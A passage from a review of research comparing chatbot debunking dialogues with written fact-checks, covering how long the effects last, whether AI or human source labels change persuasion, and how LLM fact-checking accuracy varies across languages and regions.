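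Xu and colleagues' result suggests that a long conversation with a chatbot can do more than a brief look at a leaflet. The three-country trial suggests that a good page of text is at least as useful as a chatbot if parents will spare only a few minutes. Neither trial shows how the two would compare if parents spent 12 minutes on each.

A Chinese trial by Hou and colleagues did find an effect on behaviour. Parents who had access to a chatbot for two weeks were almost four times as likely as the control group to book or obtain the vaccine for their daughters. The control group received nothing, however, so a good leaflet might have worked too.

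### Miscaptioned photographs

In the trial by Jaidka and colleagues, the chatbot and the static text both explained what was wrong with each photograph, so they differed mainly in format.

Unlike the persuasive chatbots in the other trials, theirs questioned participants before giving a verdict. One American participant saw a photograph with the claim that more than 200,000 Amish voters had registered to vote for Trump in Pennsylvania in 2024. The photograph actually showed a parade in Ohio in 2020. When the chatbot asked how the place and date might affect the claim, the participant replied that Ohio has a lot of Amish people, which made the march "more truthful". The chatbot then pointed out the mismatch, which a written explanation could have done in a sentence, and asked another question before calling the claim misleading.

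Some participants also complained that the chatbot repeated itself or took two minutes to reply. A quicker and more flexible chatbot might have done better.

The chatbot had the largest immediate effect on discernment, at d = 0.097, compared with 0.042 for the static text. On the five-point scale, the chatbot group scored 3.27, the static group 3.23 and the control group 3.21. Jaidka and colleagues compare each correction with the control group but don't compare the corrections with one another. Based on their figures, the gap of 0.03 points between the chatbot and the text has a p-value of about 0.2. In a second analysis that uses every individual answer, the gap is 0.06 points, about twice its standard error. The chatbot may have a real but tiny advantage over the text.

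A week later, the chatbot group's discernment had dropped by 0.100 points relative to the control group (p = .090). The change was −0.014 for the static text and +0.017 for the links. Jaidka and colleagues interpret this as a real decline specific to the chatbot, and argue that richer, more interactive corrections faded more.

The pooled data are too weak to support this. The 95% confidence interval for the chatbot's decline runs from about −0.22 to +0.02. Since the immediate gain was 0.06 points, the chatbot group could have kept the gain, lost it or ended up worse than the control group. The chatbot's decline was 0.09 points larger than the static text's (p roughly 0.14). The order of the three estimates adds little evidence, because chance would produce it one time in six if all three corrections had faded equally.

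The researchers also rely on two results from single countries. In India, the chatbot's decline was highly significant (p = .0008) when they used only the last false item from the first session as the starting point. But on this measure all three corrected groups seemed to decline, by 0.24, 0.26 and 0.53 points, which could happen if the control group had done unusually badly on that one item. With the average of all items as the starting point, the chatbot's decline was 0.16 points (p = .075).

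The result from Singapore (p = .015) comes from only 113 people and is one of many comparisons. In the United States, the chatbot group showed no decline, and it did somewhat better than the control group on a later set of questions (p = .064). Jaidka and colleagues found no sign that the effects differed between countries (p = .77), so it makes more sense to rely on the pooled estimate than to explain India and Singapore separately.

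Many of the photographs in the follow-up were new to the participants, so even a clear decline would not show that they had gone back to believing the original captions.

### Election rumours

*AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of format alone. GPT-4o wrote articles against rumours about the 2024 US election, and a chatbot running on the same model presented the articles' arguments in conversation. Both formats therefore used the same model and main arguments, although the chatbot could also answer questions.

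This was prebunking, or warning people about a false claim before they encounter it. The researchers surveyed 5,432 registered voters in the two weeks before the election. Some participants read or chatted about rumours that dead people remained on the voter rolls, and others about rumours that non-citizens could swing results in Arizona and Nevada. A control group read or chatted about voting plans and the voting rights of people with criminal convictions. Everyone then read two real articles that spread the rumours and rated their agreement from 0 to 10.

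The chatbot followed a script. It offered a refresher on claims of election fraud, presented the arguments against one rumour, asked for a reaction, did the same for the next rumour, and then asked whether the person now thought differently about the claims.

With both formats combined, prebunking lowered agreement with the rumours by 0.32 points right away and by 0.20 points after the election, one to three weeks later, so about 63% of the effect remained. Agreement with rumours on the topic people hadn't discussed also fell, by 0.48 points at first and 0.44 later.

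Linegar and colleagues conclude that the two formats performed comparably, but the estimated effects in their appendix are larger for the article. It lowered agreement by 0.66 points at first and 0.48 at follow-up, compared with 0.29 and 0.16 for the chatbot. The difference has a p-value of about 0.05 at first and about 0.27 at follow-up. The researchers had predicted that the chatbot would have the stronger effect.

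About 90% of participants were assigned to the chatbot, and only 624 people were given an article, half of them in the control group. With so few people, the article's true advantage could be much smaller or larger than these figures suggest. Still, the data make a large advantage for the chatbot unlikely.

One reason the chatbot did poorly is that 31% of the people assigned to it sent fewer than three messages. Participants had to leave the survey to open a separate chat page, and some evidently didn't. If none of these people changed their minds, the effect on the rest would be about 0.42 points, still less than the article's 0.66. For an organisation choosing between the two formats, the relevant figure is the lower average across everyone assigned to the chatbot, since people who ignore a chatbot don't benefit from it.

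AI wrote the text in both formats, but in an earlier experiment Linegar and colleagues found no evidence that AI-written articles of this kind were less effective than human-written ones.

### Why the early gap seems to last

In the trials on psychology myths, vaccination and election rumours, the chatbot and the text lost roughly the same number of points. On psychology myths, the dialogue lost 17 points and the passage lost 15. The conversational chatbot and the agency text each lost about 5 points of intention to vaccinate. On election rumours, the chatbot lost 0.13 points and the article lost 0.18.

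If two corrections lose the same number of points, the one that started stronger keeps a larger share. A correction that starts with an effect of 30 points and loses 10 retains 67%, while one that starts with 20 and loses 10 retains 50%. This is why retention was higher for the chatbot in the psychology myths trial and higher for the text in the other two. The difference in retention doesn't necessarily mean that people remember conversations better than written text, or the reverse.

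This pattern is tentative because it comes from only three trials with wide margins of error. If it holds, the first-day gap between a chatbot and a text is a reasonable guide to the gap a month or two later. A short trial would then help an organisation choose between the two, though it wouldn't show how much of either effect would last.

The trials also suggest that written corrections can last longer than the earlier fact-check experiments implied. The agency text kept about 60% of its effect after 45 days, and the psychology passages kept 44% of theirs after two months. In the first large trial of debunking dialogues, the strongest evidence of durability was that belief hardly rebounded in the group that talked to the chatbot. By the same measure, the psychology passages did almost as well as the dialogue, since their readers kept 86% of their initial drop in belief after two months,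 compared with 88% for the people who talked to the model.

Some of the durability that researchers have credited to chatbots may therefore come from how they set up their trials. They recruited people who strongly believed a claim and had them spend several minutes on the evidence against it. The effect of reading a text seems to last well under those conditions too.

The chatbot did better only on psychology myths, and the reason is less clear. That chatbot was the only one of the four to receive people's own written reasons for their belief, and the text it was compared with was the only one that avoided confronting the false claim. Either difference could explain the result. On election rumours, where the chatbot and the article used the same arguments, conversation gave no visible advantage. In *Just the facts*, a single tailored message had most of the immediate effect of a full dialogue,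 which also suggests that the back-and-forth matters less than answering people's own reasons directly. But a list of facts did much worse than a dialogue on the Trump and Kirk conspiracy theories, so direct evidence without tailoring isn't always enough.

The table compares the chatbot with the text in each trial. A plus sign means the chatbot did better.

| Subject | Delay | Gap right after | Gap at follow-up | Retained by chatbot | Retained by text |
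|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology myths (0–100) | 2 months | +9.8 | +8.1 (p ≈ .10) | 55% | 44% |
| HPV vaccination, conversational chatbot (0–100) | 45 days | −5.2 | −5.6 | About 25% | About 60% |
| HPV vaccination, default chatbot (0–100) | 45 days | About −2, not significant | No significant gap reported | Not distinguishable from zero | About 60% |
| Miscaptioned photographs (1–5) | 1 week | +0.03 (p ≈ .2) | Chatbot fell by 0.09 more (p ≈ .14) | | |
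| Election rumours (0–10) | 1 to 3 weeks | −0.37 (p ≈ .05) | −0.31 (p ≈ .27) | 56% | 72% |

### The trial that is missing

None of these trials compared debunking dialogues with professional fact-checks, on the same claims and for the same amount of time, and then followed people for months. Such a trial would be fairly easy to design.

Researchers could start with 20 or more false claims that a fact-checking organisation has already covered, plus some true ones to measure discernment. They would need many claims because the durability of corrections varies so much between claims. Participants would rate all of them, and the researchers would then randomly pick one of the false claims each person believed. Picking the highest-rated claim, as in the psychology trial, risks regression to the mean.

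One group would read the published fact-check, with its verdict at the top. A second would discuss the same claim with a chatbot that tries to debunk it, and a control group would chat about something unrelated. The fact-checking organisation could run the chatbot itself, so that both corrections could truthfully carry its name. Each correction would take about eight minutes, and people who finished the article early could follow its links to the sources.

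A fourth group could read a single article that the model wrote in response to their own reasons. Comparing the article with the dialogue would show what the live exchange adds. Corbett and Tangen suggest a similar test with "yoked" scripts, which contain the same information as a conversation but require no input from the reader.

Everyone, including the control group, would rate the same claim again after two months and six months. The main result would be the difference between the dialogue and the fact-check at two months. Comparing each only with the control group would bring back the confusion over which effects were "still significant".

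The trial would have to be several times larger than the psychology one, which had just over 100 people per group in its long-term analysis. If ratings varied as much as they did there, detecting a gap of 8 points would require about 250 people per group at follow-up, and showing that the two corrections were equivalent to within 5 points would require about 700. If a third of participants dropped out by two months, as in the first large trial of debunking dialogues, the researchers would need to start with about 1,050 people per group to have 700 left.

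## Whether it matters who the reader thinks is speaking

In the three-country vaccination trial, parents knew whether they were reading a public health agency's advice or talking to an AI, so the agency's name may have helped its text outperform the chatbots. Other researchers have produced the messages in the same way for everyone and changed only who people thought was speaking. An AI label had no clear advantage over a human one in any of these experiments, and in one a human label nearly doubled the effect. None of the researchers reported whether the label changes how long a correction lasts.

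### Expertise and trustworthiness

Psychologists usually divide a source's credibility into expertise and trustworthiness. Ecker and Antonio (2021), in *Can you believe it?*, define expertise as the ability to make accurate statements and trustworthiness as the willingness to pass on what one believes is correct. A mining company's chemist, for example, may have the expertise to know what is in a river and still have a reason to lie about it.

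Their first experiment tested expertise and trustworthiness separately. Fifty-three Australian students read short news reports, one of which blamed pollution from a mine for killing fish. Near the end of most reports, a named person denied the claim. The researchers varied that person's job to make them more or less expert and more or less trustworthy. Ten minutes later, the students answered questions about the events, and the researchers scored how much the answers still relied on the original claim, from 0 to 10.

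Without a denial, the average score was 5.3. Denials from untrustworthy people left it at 5.0 to 5.2, while denials from trustworthy people lowered it to 4.3 to 4.4. The speaker's expertise made no detectable difference.

Guillory and Geraci (2013) had found the same pattern, but it does not always appear. In Ecker and Antonio's second experiment, with 68 students, denials had no effect, whoever made them. The researchers suspect that rating the credibility of every message while reading made the students sceptical. *Vaccination against misinformation* also reports that trustworthy sources did no better than expert ones.

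The denials in Ecker and Antonio's reports gave no evidence, so readers had little to judge them by except the speaker. The source may matter less in a debunking dialogue, which gives plenty of evidence. But if trustworthiness counts for more than expertise, a chatbot's wide knowledge won't help it much unless people also believe it has no reason to mislead them. The British Leave voters who resisted a fact-check from *The Guardian* seem to have judged the paper by whose side it was on.

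### The argument that an AI label helps

Some researchers expected people to accept corrections more readily from a machine. Their argument has three steps:

1. People see machines as neutral, because a chatbot has no party, career or reputation to protect.
2. A neutral machine is less threatening than a person. Admitting to someone else that you were wrong about vaccines is embarrassing, and being pressed to change your mind can feel like a loss of freedom.
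3. People who feel less threatened argue back less, so the evidence has more effect.

Earlier research gives some support for each step. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which Republicans rated news and fact-checks credited to AI as less biased than those credited to people. It also cites evidence that people worry less about being judged by a computer, and that they resist persuasion less when the persuader has fewer human features.

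This reasoning could still fail at any step. People may think that a chatbot reflects the politics of the company that built it, or they may find it more annoying to lose an argument to a program than to a person.

### The same model under two labels

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment that ScienceUpFirst summarised. Each of 955 participants described a belief, and GPT-4o argued against it for two rounds. About half named a conspiracy theory, and the rest named another claim that most experts reject. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that it was an "expert". They also varied whether the model wrote in a human-like style.

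Belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other claims. Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference.

The experiment could have missed a small difference between the labels, and the published figures allow a rough estimate of its size. The comparison between the two kinds of belief, which also split the sample roughly in half, had a margin of error of 2.4 points. If the label comparison was about as precise, its p-value of more than 0.25 means the estimated gap was below 1.4 points, so the true gap was probably less than 4 points.

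Boissin and colleagues also report a Bayes factor, which measures how much better one explanation predicts the data than another. It favours "no effect" by more than 500,000 to 1, but it covers six possible effects at once, including the label, the style and their combinations with each other and with the kind of belief. Split into six equal factors, that is about 9 to 1 for each effect, which is still moderate evidence that the label did not matter.

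A bigger problem is that "expert" does not necessarily mean a human. When people in the expert group commented on the study afterwards, 45% clearly described their partner as a person and 21% suspected an AI. The rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI did not change the result, but it meant the groups were no longer strictly random.

Ballot and colleagues disguised the AI more carefully. Their 554 participants, from the United States and Britain, had negative views of COVID-19 vaccines and believed a conspiracy theory about the disease. All of them debated the theory with Claude Sonnet 4, but only some knew they were talking to an AI. The others thought their partner was a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training. To make the human label believable, the researchers added delays and occasional spelling mistakes, and ran the study only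 during office hours. A second copy of the model rewrote the replies in a human-sounding tone under both labels, so that the style would be the same.

Belief fell by 7 points under the AI label and by about 13 under the human label, while it rose by 0.8 points in a control group that chatted about the fire service. The gap between the labels was 5.9 points (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 9.2). Which of the three human roles participants had been told about made no difference.

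The results also contradict the first two steps of the argument for an AI label. Participants rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human (d = 0.52) and as somewhat more threatening to their freedom and self-image. The label had no clear effect on how much they argued back.

Differences in perceived neutrality statistically accounted for 3.9 of the 5.9 points. But participants rated neutrality after the debate, and being convinced may well have made them see the other side as fair. The result also may not apply to every human source, because the roles may have seemed unusually harmless. A trainee social worker has less obvious authority or interest in the matter than a government scientist.

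### Why the two experiments disagree

Differences in how many participants believed their partner was human could explain much of the disagreement. If that belief makes a difference of 5.9 points, but only 45% of the expert group in the earlier experiment held it, the average gap between the labels would be 2.6 points, which Boissin and colleagues could easily have missed.

Ballot and colleagues' result may also be too large. They removed 87 people, about a third of the human-label group, for doubting that their partner was human, which left about 180. They did not screen the AI-label group in a similar way. The people removed may have been the most suspicious, leaving those who would have been easier to persuade under any label. The researchers found no difference between the two sets in initial belief, age or education, and adjusting for a difference in gender did not change the result,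 but they did not compare how trusting people were.

The exclusions probably don't explain the whole gap. If the 87 excluded participants had changed their minds as much as the AI-label group did, the average drop under the human label would have been about 11 points, still 4 more than under the AI label. If none of them had changed their minds, the difference would have been 1.7 points, which could be chance.

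Ballot and colleagues suggest that the topic matters, because health affects people personally and earlier research found that they are particularly wary of medical advice from AI. But in the first trials of debunking dialogues, which all accurately labelled the AI, the effect was about as large for COVID-19 theories as for others. For the general public, an AI label does not seem to weaken corrections about COVID-19 more than corrections on other topics, although it may for people who already distrust the vaccine.

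Another possibility is that opinions of AI had worsened by the time of the later experiment, as people encountered more low-quality AI content and more reports of chatbot errors. To separate this from the effect of the topic, researchers would have to test health claims and other claims under both labels in the same month, then repeat the experiment later.

Rewriting the replies to sound human may also have put the AI label at a disadvantage, because it made them less polite, and people may dislike that more in a chatbot than in a person. This explanation is weaker, since Boissin and colleagues varied the style and found no sign that its effect depended on the label.

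A third experiment favors human experts, but less clearly than it first appears. In *Artificial Influence?* (Goel et al., 2025), 1,690 Americans discussed a false or unsupported belief with GPT-4o for up to five rounds. The researchers told each participant that they were talking to ChatGPT, an expert on the topic, or another survey participant who disagreed with them. All three groups became less certain of their beliefs, and 29% of participants switched to the accurate view.

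The expert label worked significantly better than the fellow-participant label, but the ChatGPT label did not. This doesn't establish that the expert label worked better than the ChatGPT label, because the two weren't compared directly. The argument from neutrality predicts that the ChatGPT label would work better on people who considered AI objective or knowledgeable, but the study found no sign of this.

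In Goel (2025), *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, one of the researchers concludes that the content of a message probably matters more than who people think is speaking. She warns that this could change if trust in AI falls, and that organisations would then be tempted to put human names on machine-written messages. Ballot and colleagues' result suggests that this temptation may already exist.

### Labels on written text

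Researchers can control written messages more tightly than conversations, because every reader sees the same words. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some readers were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some were told that a human policy expert did, and the rest saw no label.

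The messages raised support for the policies by 9.7 points on average. Messages with the AI label raised support about as much as messages with no label, and 1.0 point less than messages with the human label, with a confidence interval from 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more. Over 89% of readers believed the label they saw, so the labels were much more convincing than the conversation with an "expert". Among readers who believed the label, the AI label raised support 1.8 points less than the human label (p = 0.06).

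This makes a human advantage of 6 points unlikely for that kind of message. But the result may not apply to corrections, which usually go to people who already believe something else. The researchers deliberately chose policies on which few people had firm opinions, and a reader who doesn't much care whether colleges pay athletes has little reason to question who is speaking.

*Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) tested labels on actual corrections in three experiments with 3,978 participants. The fact-checks were labelled as written by people or as AI-assisted, meaning that an AI had either generated the fact-check or found an existing human one. They improved discernment even when readers knew AI was involved, including among readers who did not already view AI favourably.

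In some cases, Republicans saw less political bias in a fact-check when they knew that an AI had been involved. This supports the idea that machines seem neutral, at least to people who suspect human fact-checkers of being against them. For an organisation whose readers distrust it, openly using AI might improve its reputation for fairness, even if the corrections worked no better.

On social media, human corrections often come from ordinary users with no known expertise. In *Parental Perceptions of Dynamic Exchanges of Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Misinformation*, Tang, Burston and colleagues (2025) showed parents a Reddit-style post claiming that HPV vaccines increase the risk of autoimmune diseases. A reply corrected the post in the same words whether it came from an account called "AI_checker" or from a user. The experiment had 1,576 participants in seven groups, one of which saw no posts.

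On a five-point accuracy scale, parents who saw the bot's correction scored 3.53, those who saw the user's correction scored 3.34, and the control group scored 3.26. Only the parents who saw the bot's correction scored significantly higher than the control group, but their scores did not differ significantly from those of parents who saw the user's correction.

The label may have had little chance to influence parents, because only 46% to 60% of them could correctly say who had made the first correction. When a second false claim followed the first correction, further corrections made no difference, whether they came from a bot or a user.

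### When a chatbot seems to take sides

A chatbot could stop seeming neutral if politicians persuade the public that it favours one party. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested how this would affect its persuasiveness. Each of their 2,144 American participants held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, and discussed it with a version of ChatGPT for three rounds.

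Beforehand, some participants read that ChatGPT had learned from sources skewed towards the opposing party. The stronger version of this warning added a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party. Another group read only that AI models in general can be biased and that companies try to correct this, and the rest saw a blank screen.

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the stronger warning it fell by 0.86 points, 28% less (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The shorter partisan warning had nearly the same effect. Both made people significantly harder to persuade than the general warning did, so the added resistance came from the suggestion that ChatGPT was against their side. Democrats and Republicans reacted similarly.

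The 28% may be too low. Every group talked to the chatbot, so the experiment didn't measure how much agreement would have fallen without a conversation, for instance through regression to the mean. If 0.2 points of each group's drop would have happened anyway, the chatbot's effect fell from 1.00 to 0.66 points, or by 34%.

In a comparison of the transcripts by another language model, people who read the stronger warning also wrote more and argued back more. This supports the last step of the argument for an AI label, since people who thought the speaker was hostile argued more and changed their minds less. Perceived neutrality can therefore matter a great deal, even if an AI label does not reliably create it. Most of the chatbot's effect remained despite the warning.

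General doubts about AI seem to reduce its influence less. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (2025), Spearing, Gile and colleagues gave people a misleading article by ChatGPT in favour of "trickle-down" economics, the idea that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. The article influenced readers whether it was attributed to ChatGPT or to a man. In two experiments with 1,223 participants, a passage explaining that AI can repeat human biases and invent facts lowered trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the article's influence.

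The two results fit the distinction between expertise and trustworthiness. People may already assume that a chatbot makes mistakes and judge its arguments on their merits, but become defensive when they hear that it works for the other side. The experiments are only loosely comparable, because one used a conversation that corrected people and the other used an article that misled them.

In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) found that people accept corrections even from a chatbot with a visible slant. They built two fact-checking chatbots on GPT-5.1, a liberal one that searched outlets such as *The Guardian* and a conservative one that searched outlets such as Fox News. In two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in political headlines from 1 to 5, asked a chatbot about each headline, and then rated their trust again.

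When the chatbot correctly called a headline false, trust in the headline fell by about 0.8 points, and the perceived distance between the chatbot's politics and the participant's made no detectable difference. Perceived slant mattered only for true headlines, and only in the experiment that assigned people to both chatbots. In that experiment, people gained less trust in a true headline that favoured the other side if the chatbot also seemed to favour that side.

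In the other experiment, people chose their own chatbot, and 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning one while 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. A service that can persuade both sides may therefore still reach only one.

The slant of these chatbots affected what they wrote as well as how they were perceived. Both also had to cite fact-checking sites where possible, which would have made their evidence more alike. DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment is better evidence about perceived bias because the chatbot had the same instructions in every group. The results may also differ because people in one study were left to infer the slant from a list of news outlets, while those in the other were explicitly warned about it.

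### Whether a label affects how long a correction lasts

It is unknown whether an AI label affects how long a correction lasts, because none of these experiments reports what people believed days or weeks later. Horvath and colleagues did follow up their fact-check about migrants, but too little of its effect remained to compare the effects of the newspapers' names, and they did not test an AI label.

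Debriefing makes such follow-ups difficult. Ballot and colleagues told participants the speaker's real identity at the end of the session, as researchers who use a false label normally do. Anyone who returned a month later would have known that the "journalist" was a chatbot.

Labels could affect how long a correction lasts. *The continued influence effect and situation models* describes how credibility may shape the memory that people form, by affecting how deeply they process a message and what they think about while reading it. Suppose two people's belief in a false claim falls from 80 to 65 after the same conversation. One trusted the speaker and thought through the evidence, while the other suspected a trick. A month later, the suspicious person may remember less of the evidence and drift back towards 80.

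It may also matter when people learn about the source. In experiments with retracted news, credibility affected how much people relied on the false claim if they knew about the source beforehand, but not if they found out afterwards. If the same is true of chatbots, a politician's attack on AI would make people resist future corrections without undoing those they had already accepted.

But people may forget who corrected them and remember the evidence, and the evidence seems to be what makes debunking dialogues work. Many of the parents in Tang and colleagues' experiment could not identify the source even in the same session. As people forget the label, a correction from a distrusted source could become as persuasive as one from a trusted source. In what psychologists call the sleeper effect, a message becomes more persuasive as people forget their reason for discounting it. A correction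 labeled as AI would then keep a larger share of its initial effect than one labeled as human, although its initial effect was smaller.

Trials comparing chatbots with written text suggest a different outcome, because the first-day gap between the two was still there weeks later. Ballot and colleagues found immediate effects, relative to the control group, of 7.9 points for the AI label and 13.8 for the human label. If each effect shrank by 4 points, the human label would still be 5.9 points ahead and would have kept 71% of its initial effect, compared with 49% for the AI label.

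To settle this, researchers could have a fact-checker and a language model write a correction together, then tell half the readers only about the fact-checker's part and the other half only about the model's. Both descriptions would be true, so the researchers would have no deception to reveal before the follow-up. If the gap between the labels started at d = 0.30, as in Ballot and colleagues' experiment, and half of it remained after a month, they would need about 700 people per group at follow-up to detect the remaining gap.

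## Whether chatbot corrections work across countries and languages

Chatbots have changed people's intentions or decisions in China, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States. But the evidence that their corrections last for months comes from conversations in English. Models check facts less accurately in some languages and for some regions. Researchers don't yet know whether their corrections are also less persuasive, or fade sooner, in those languages and regions.

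### Where researchers have run the trials

More than 80% of misinformation research takes place in the Global North, according to reviews cited in *Towards the study of world misinformation* (Ronzani, 2025). Research on debunking dialogues is at least as concentrated there. The trials on conspiracy theories that participants chose themselves, on antisemitic theories and on the Trump and Kirk shootings all used American participants. Ballot and colleagues work in the Netherlands and Germany, but they recruited only Americans and Britons, through the online panel Prolific.

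Such panels also miss many people within each country. Ronzani points out that their members are typically young, educated, urban and comfortable with technology. Even studies in poorer countries often leave out people who can't read well or have no internet access.

Jaidka and colleagues included participants from India and Singapore, and theirs is the only chatbot trial described here with a delayed measurement from Asia or Africa, taken after one week. The replies they quote from these participants are in English.

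### A vaccine chatbot in Chinese schools

The best evidence from another language comes from China. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, randomly assigned 180 classes at ten middle schools in Shanghai and Anhui Province. Parents of unvaccinated girls in half of the classes could use a chatbot for two weeks, while those in the other classes received only the usual local promotion of the vaccine. The analysis covers 2,671 parents.

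The chatbot ran on GPT-4 and took its information from a database of official Chinese health sources, which public health experts had checked. Parents could open it in WeChat, China's main messaging app, and choose between a detailed "expert" and a warmer "nurse". The researchers sent them a link to the chatbot every four days.

After two weeks, 7.1% of parents in the chatbot group had booked or obtained the vaccine for their daughters, compared with 1.8% of the control group. In the chatbot group, 75 parents had only booked an appointment and 17 had a vaccinated daughter, compared with 24 and 1 in the control group. The researchers checked vaccinations against official records but relied on parents' own reports for appointments. The wait for the most popular version of the vaccine can be six months or more, so some of those bookings may not have led to vaccination.

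The chatbot had less effect on what parents thought. Their scores for judging four statements about HPV rumours improved by 0.32 points out of 4 relative to the control group, a small effect (roughly d = 0.2). Their willingness to vaccinate and their confidence in the vaccine did not change significantly more than the control group's.

Bookings rose while willingness did not, perhaps because the chatbot mainly helped willing parents to act. About three-quarters of the parents were already willing at the start, and many of their questions were practical ones about eligibility, cost or where to go. The chatbot also seems to have sent many parents to a doctor or nurse, since 49.1% consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 17.6% of the control group. The repeated reminders could explain part of both results, because the control group received none.

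*New AI chatbot for parents improves HPV vaccine uptake*, a summary from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, emphasises the result in rural areas, where parents with the chatbot were 8.81 times as likely to book or obtain the vaccine. The confidence interval, 2.74 to 28.35, includes the overall figure of 3.85. The chatbot helped in rural areas, but the trial doesn't show that it helped more there than in Shanghai.

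Hou and colleagues surveyed parents only once after the trial began, at the end of the two weeks. Some parents had used the chatbot days earlier, but the researchers did not measure beliefs right after each conversation, so they could not calculate retention.

### Scripted chatbots in Kenya and Nigeria

Leah Rosenzweig and Molly Offer-Westort's *Conversations with a concern-addressing chatbot increase COVID-19 vaccination intentions* tested a simpler chatbot on Facebook with people in Kenya and Nigeria who had not been vaccinated against COVID-19. The chatbot used scripted replies instead of a language model. The researchers first tried several answers to each common concern, then compared a chatbot that gave the best answers with one that delivered fixed messages in the style of a public service announcement.

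*The US Just Changed Vaccine Guidance. Can AI Help Families Decide?*, a Center for Global Development post by one of the study's researchers, reports that a chatbot that answered people's concerns raised their willingness and intention to get vaccinated more than fixed messages did. The difference was largest among the most hesitant, who also had the most room to change. The study measured intentions, not actual vaccinations.

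Both groups used a chatbot on the same platform, so this comparison suggests that answering people's own concerns helps in Kenya and Nigeria, as it seems to in the United States. It also suggests that a chatbot can answer those concerns without a language model.

An earlier experiment, reported in *Battling the Coronavirus Infodemic Among Social Media Users in Kenya and Nigeria* (Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey, 2022), tested measures against false COVID-19 posts with about 15,000 people on Facebook Messenger. Warning flags and suggestions of related articles, both of which social media platforms use, had no effect on people's intentions to share false posts. Prompts to think about accuracy reduced those intentions by 2.3 percentage points, or 4.9% relative to the control group. None of these measures was a debunking dialogue, so the results are better evidence about other uses of a messaging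 app than about corrections by chatbot.

The Vaccine Confidence Project's *Evaluating the effectiveness of multilingual COVID-19 vaccine chatbots* reports that chatbots on messaging apps worked better for some populations than for others.

### Accuracy differs between languages and regions

There is direct evidence that models check facts better in some languages than in others. *Poly-FEVER* (2025) tested ChatGPT 3.5 on three collections of claims, each in 11 languages. Because the claims are the same in every language, differences in subject matter can't explain the gaps. These are the shares of claims it judged correctly in six of the languages:

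| Language | General facts | Climate | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 74% | 72% |
| Chinese | 58% | 55% | 55% |
| Bengali | 56% | 41% | 43% |
| Hindi | 53% | 42% | 42% |
| Amharic | 48% | 40% | 38% |
| Arabic | 45% | 36% | 37% |

The amount of text available in a language does not fully explain such gaps. *Cross-Lingual Fact Verification* tested models in 25 languages and found that they did best in languages that use the Latin alphabet, but better in Indonesian and Polish than in German and Spanish. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review, describes a study in which translating the question into English often made the verdict more accurate, even for claims that involved sources in other languages. In those cases the model could evidently reach the right answer, but was less likely to when asked in the original language.

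Other claims are hard to check in any language because the model has less information about the places they concern. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) tested models, including GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet, on 600 statements divided equally among six regions. The models did substantially better on statements from the Global North. The gap remained when they could consult Wikipedia, and even when the researchers gave them the official fact-check.

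*Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test. It gave nine models 5,000 professionally fact-checked claims in 47 languages. Most of the tests used a plain question such as "Is this true?", asked in the language of the claim. Results differed between models and between places, and were worst for languages other than English and for claims from the Global South.

The larger models also often gave no clear verdict. GPT-4o was right up to 89% of the time when it gave one, but it did so for fewer than 40% of claims. At exactly those rates, a chatbot would judge about 36 of every 100 claims correctly and 4 incorrectly, and leave the other 60 open. Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, found a similar pattern in 61,514 claims in several languages. GPT-4o was the most accurate model, but it declined to classify 43% of the claims.

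Small models gave clear verdicts much more often than larger ones. The smallest version of Llama-2 gave one on up to 88% of the claims in Qazi and colleagues' study and was right about 60% of the time. Since 59% of the claims were false, a program that always answered "false" would have done about as well. Small models are cheap to run, so organisations with little money are the most likely to use them, and many of those organisations work in the countries where models perform worst.

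The newest model Qazi and colleagues tested was OpenAI's o1-preview, from 2024. Current models are far more capable and can often search the web, so these percentages are out of date. The gaps between languages may have narrowed, but better average scores would not show that, because a model can improve in every language and still do worst in Amharic.

Organisations can't rely on translated fact-checks to fill the gaps either. *Lost in translation* (2023) found that fact-checkers had covered only 11.7% of claims more than once, and that a third of those appeared in more than one language. That is about 4% of all claims. Some of the rest may have spread to other countries without anyone there checking them, but many are probably local.

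These studies assessed models' verdicts but didn't measure persuasion, so the effect of lower accuracy on a correction can only be inferred. A model with little information about a local rumour has less evidence to offer. Similarly, in the United States, dialogues about conspiracy theories had roughly half their usual effect when the theories concerned very recent events. A model might have just as few facts about a rumour from a district election in Nigeria, even years later. The Chinese chatbot partly avoided this problem because its database covered the local prices, rules and rumours.

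Local knowledge could also help explain why human fact-checks had such similar immediate effects in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom, since fact-checkers based in those countries or regions wrote them. A single chatbot serving all four countries would not have that advantage.

### Trust may matter, but nobody has compared countries directly

People's trust in AI probably influences how well a chatbot persuades them. In the first trials of debunking dialogues, Americans who trusted AI and institutions changed their minds more. In an experiment, DiGiuseppe and Robison made ChatGPT less persuasive by telling people that it favoured the opposing party.

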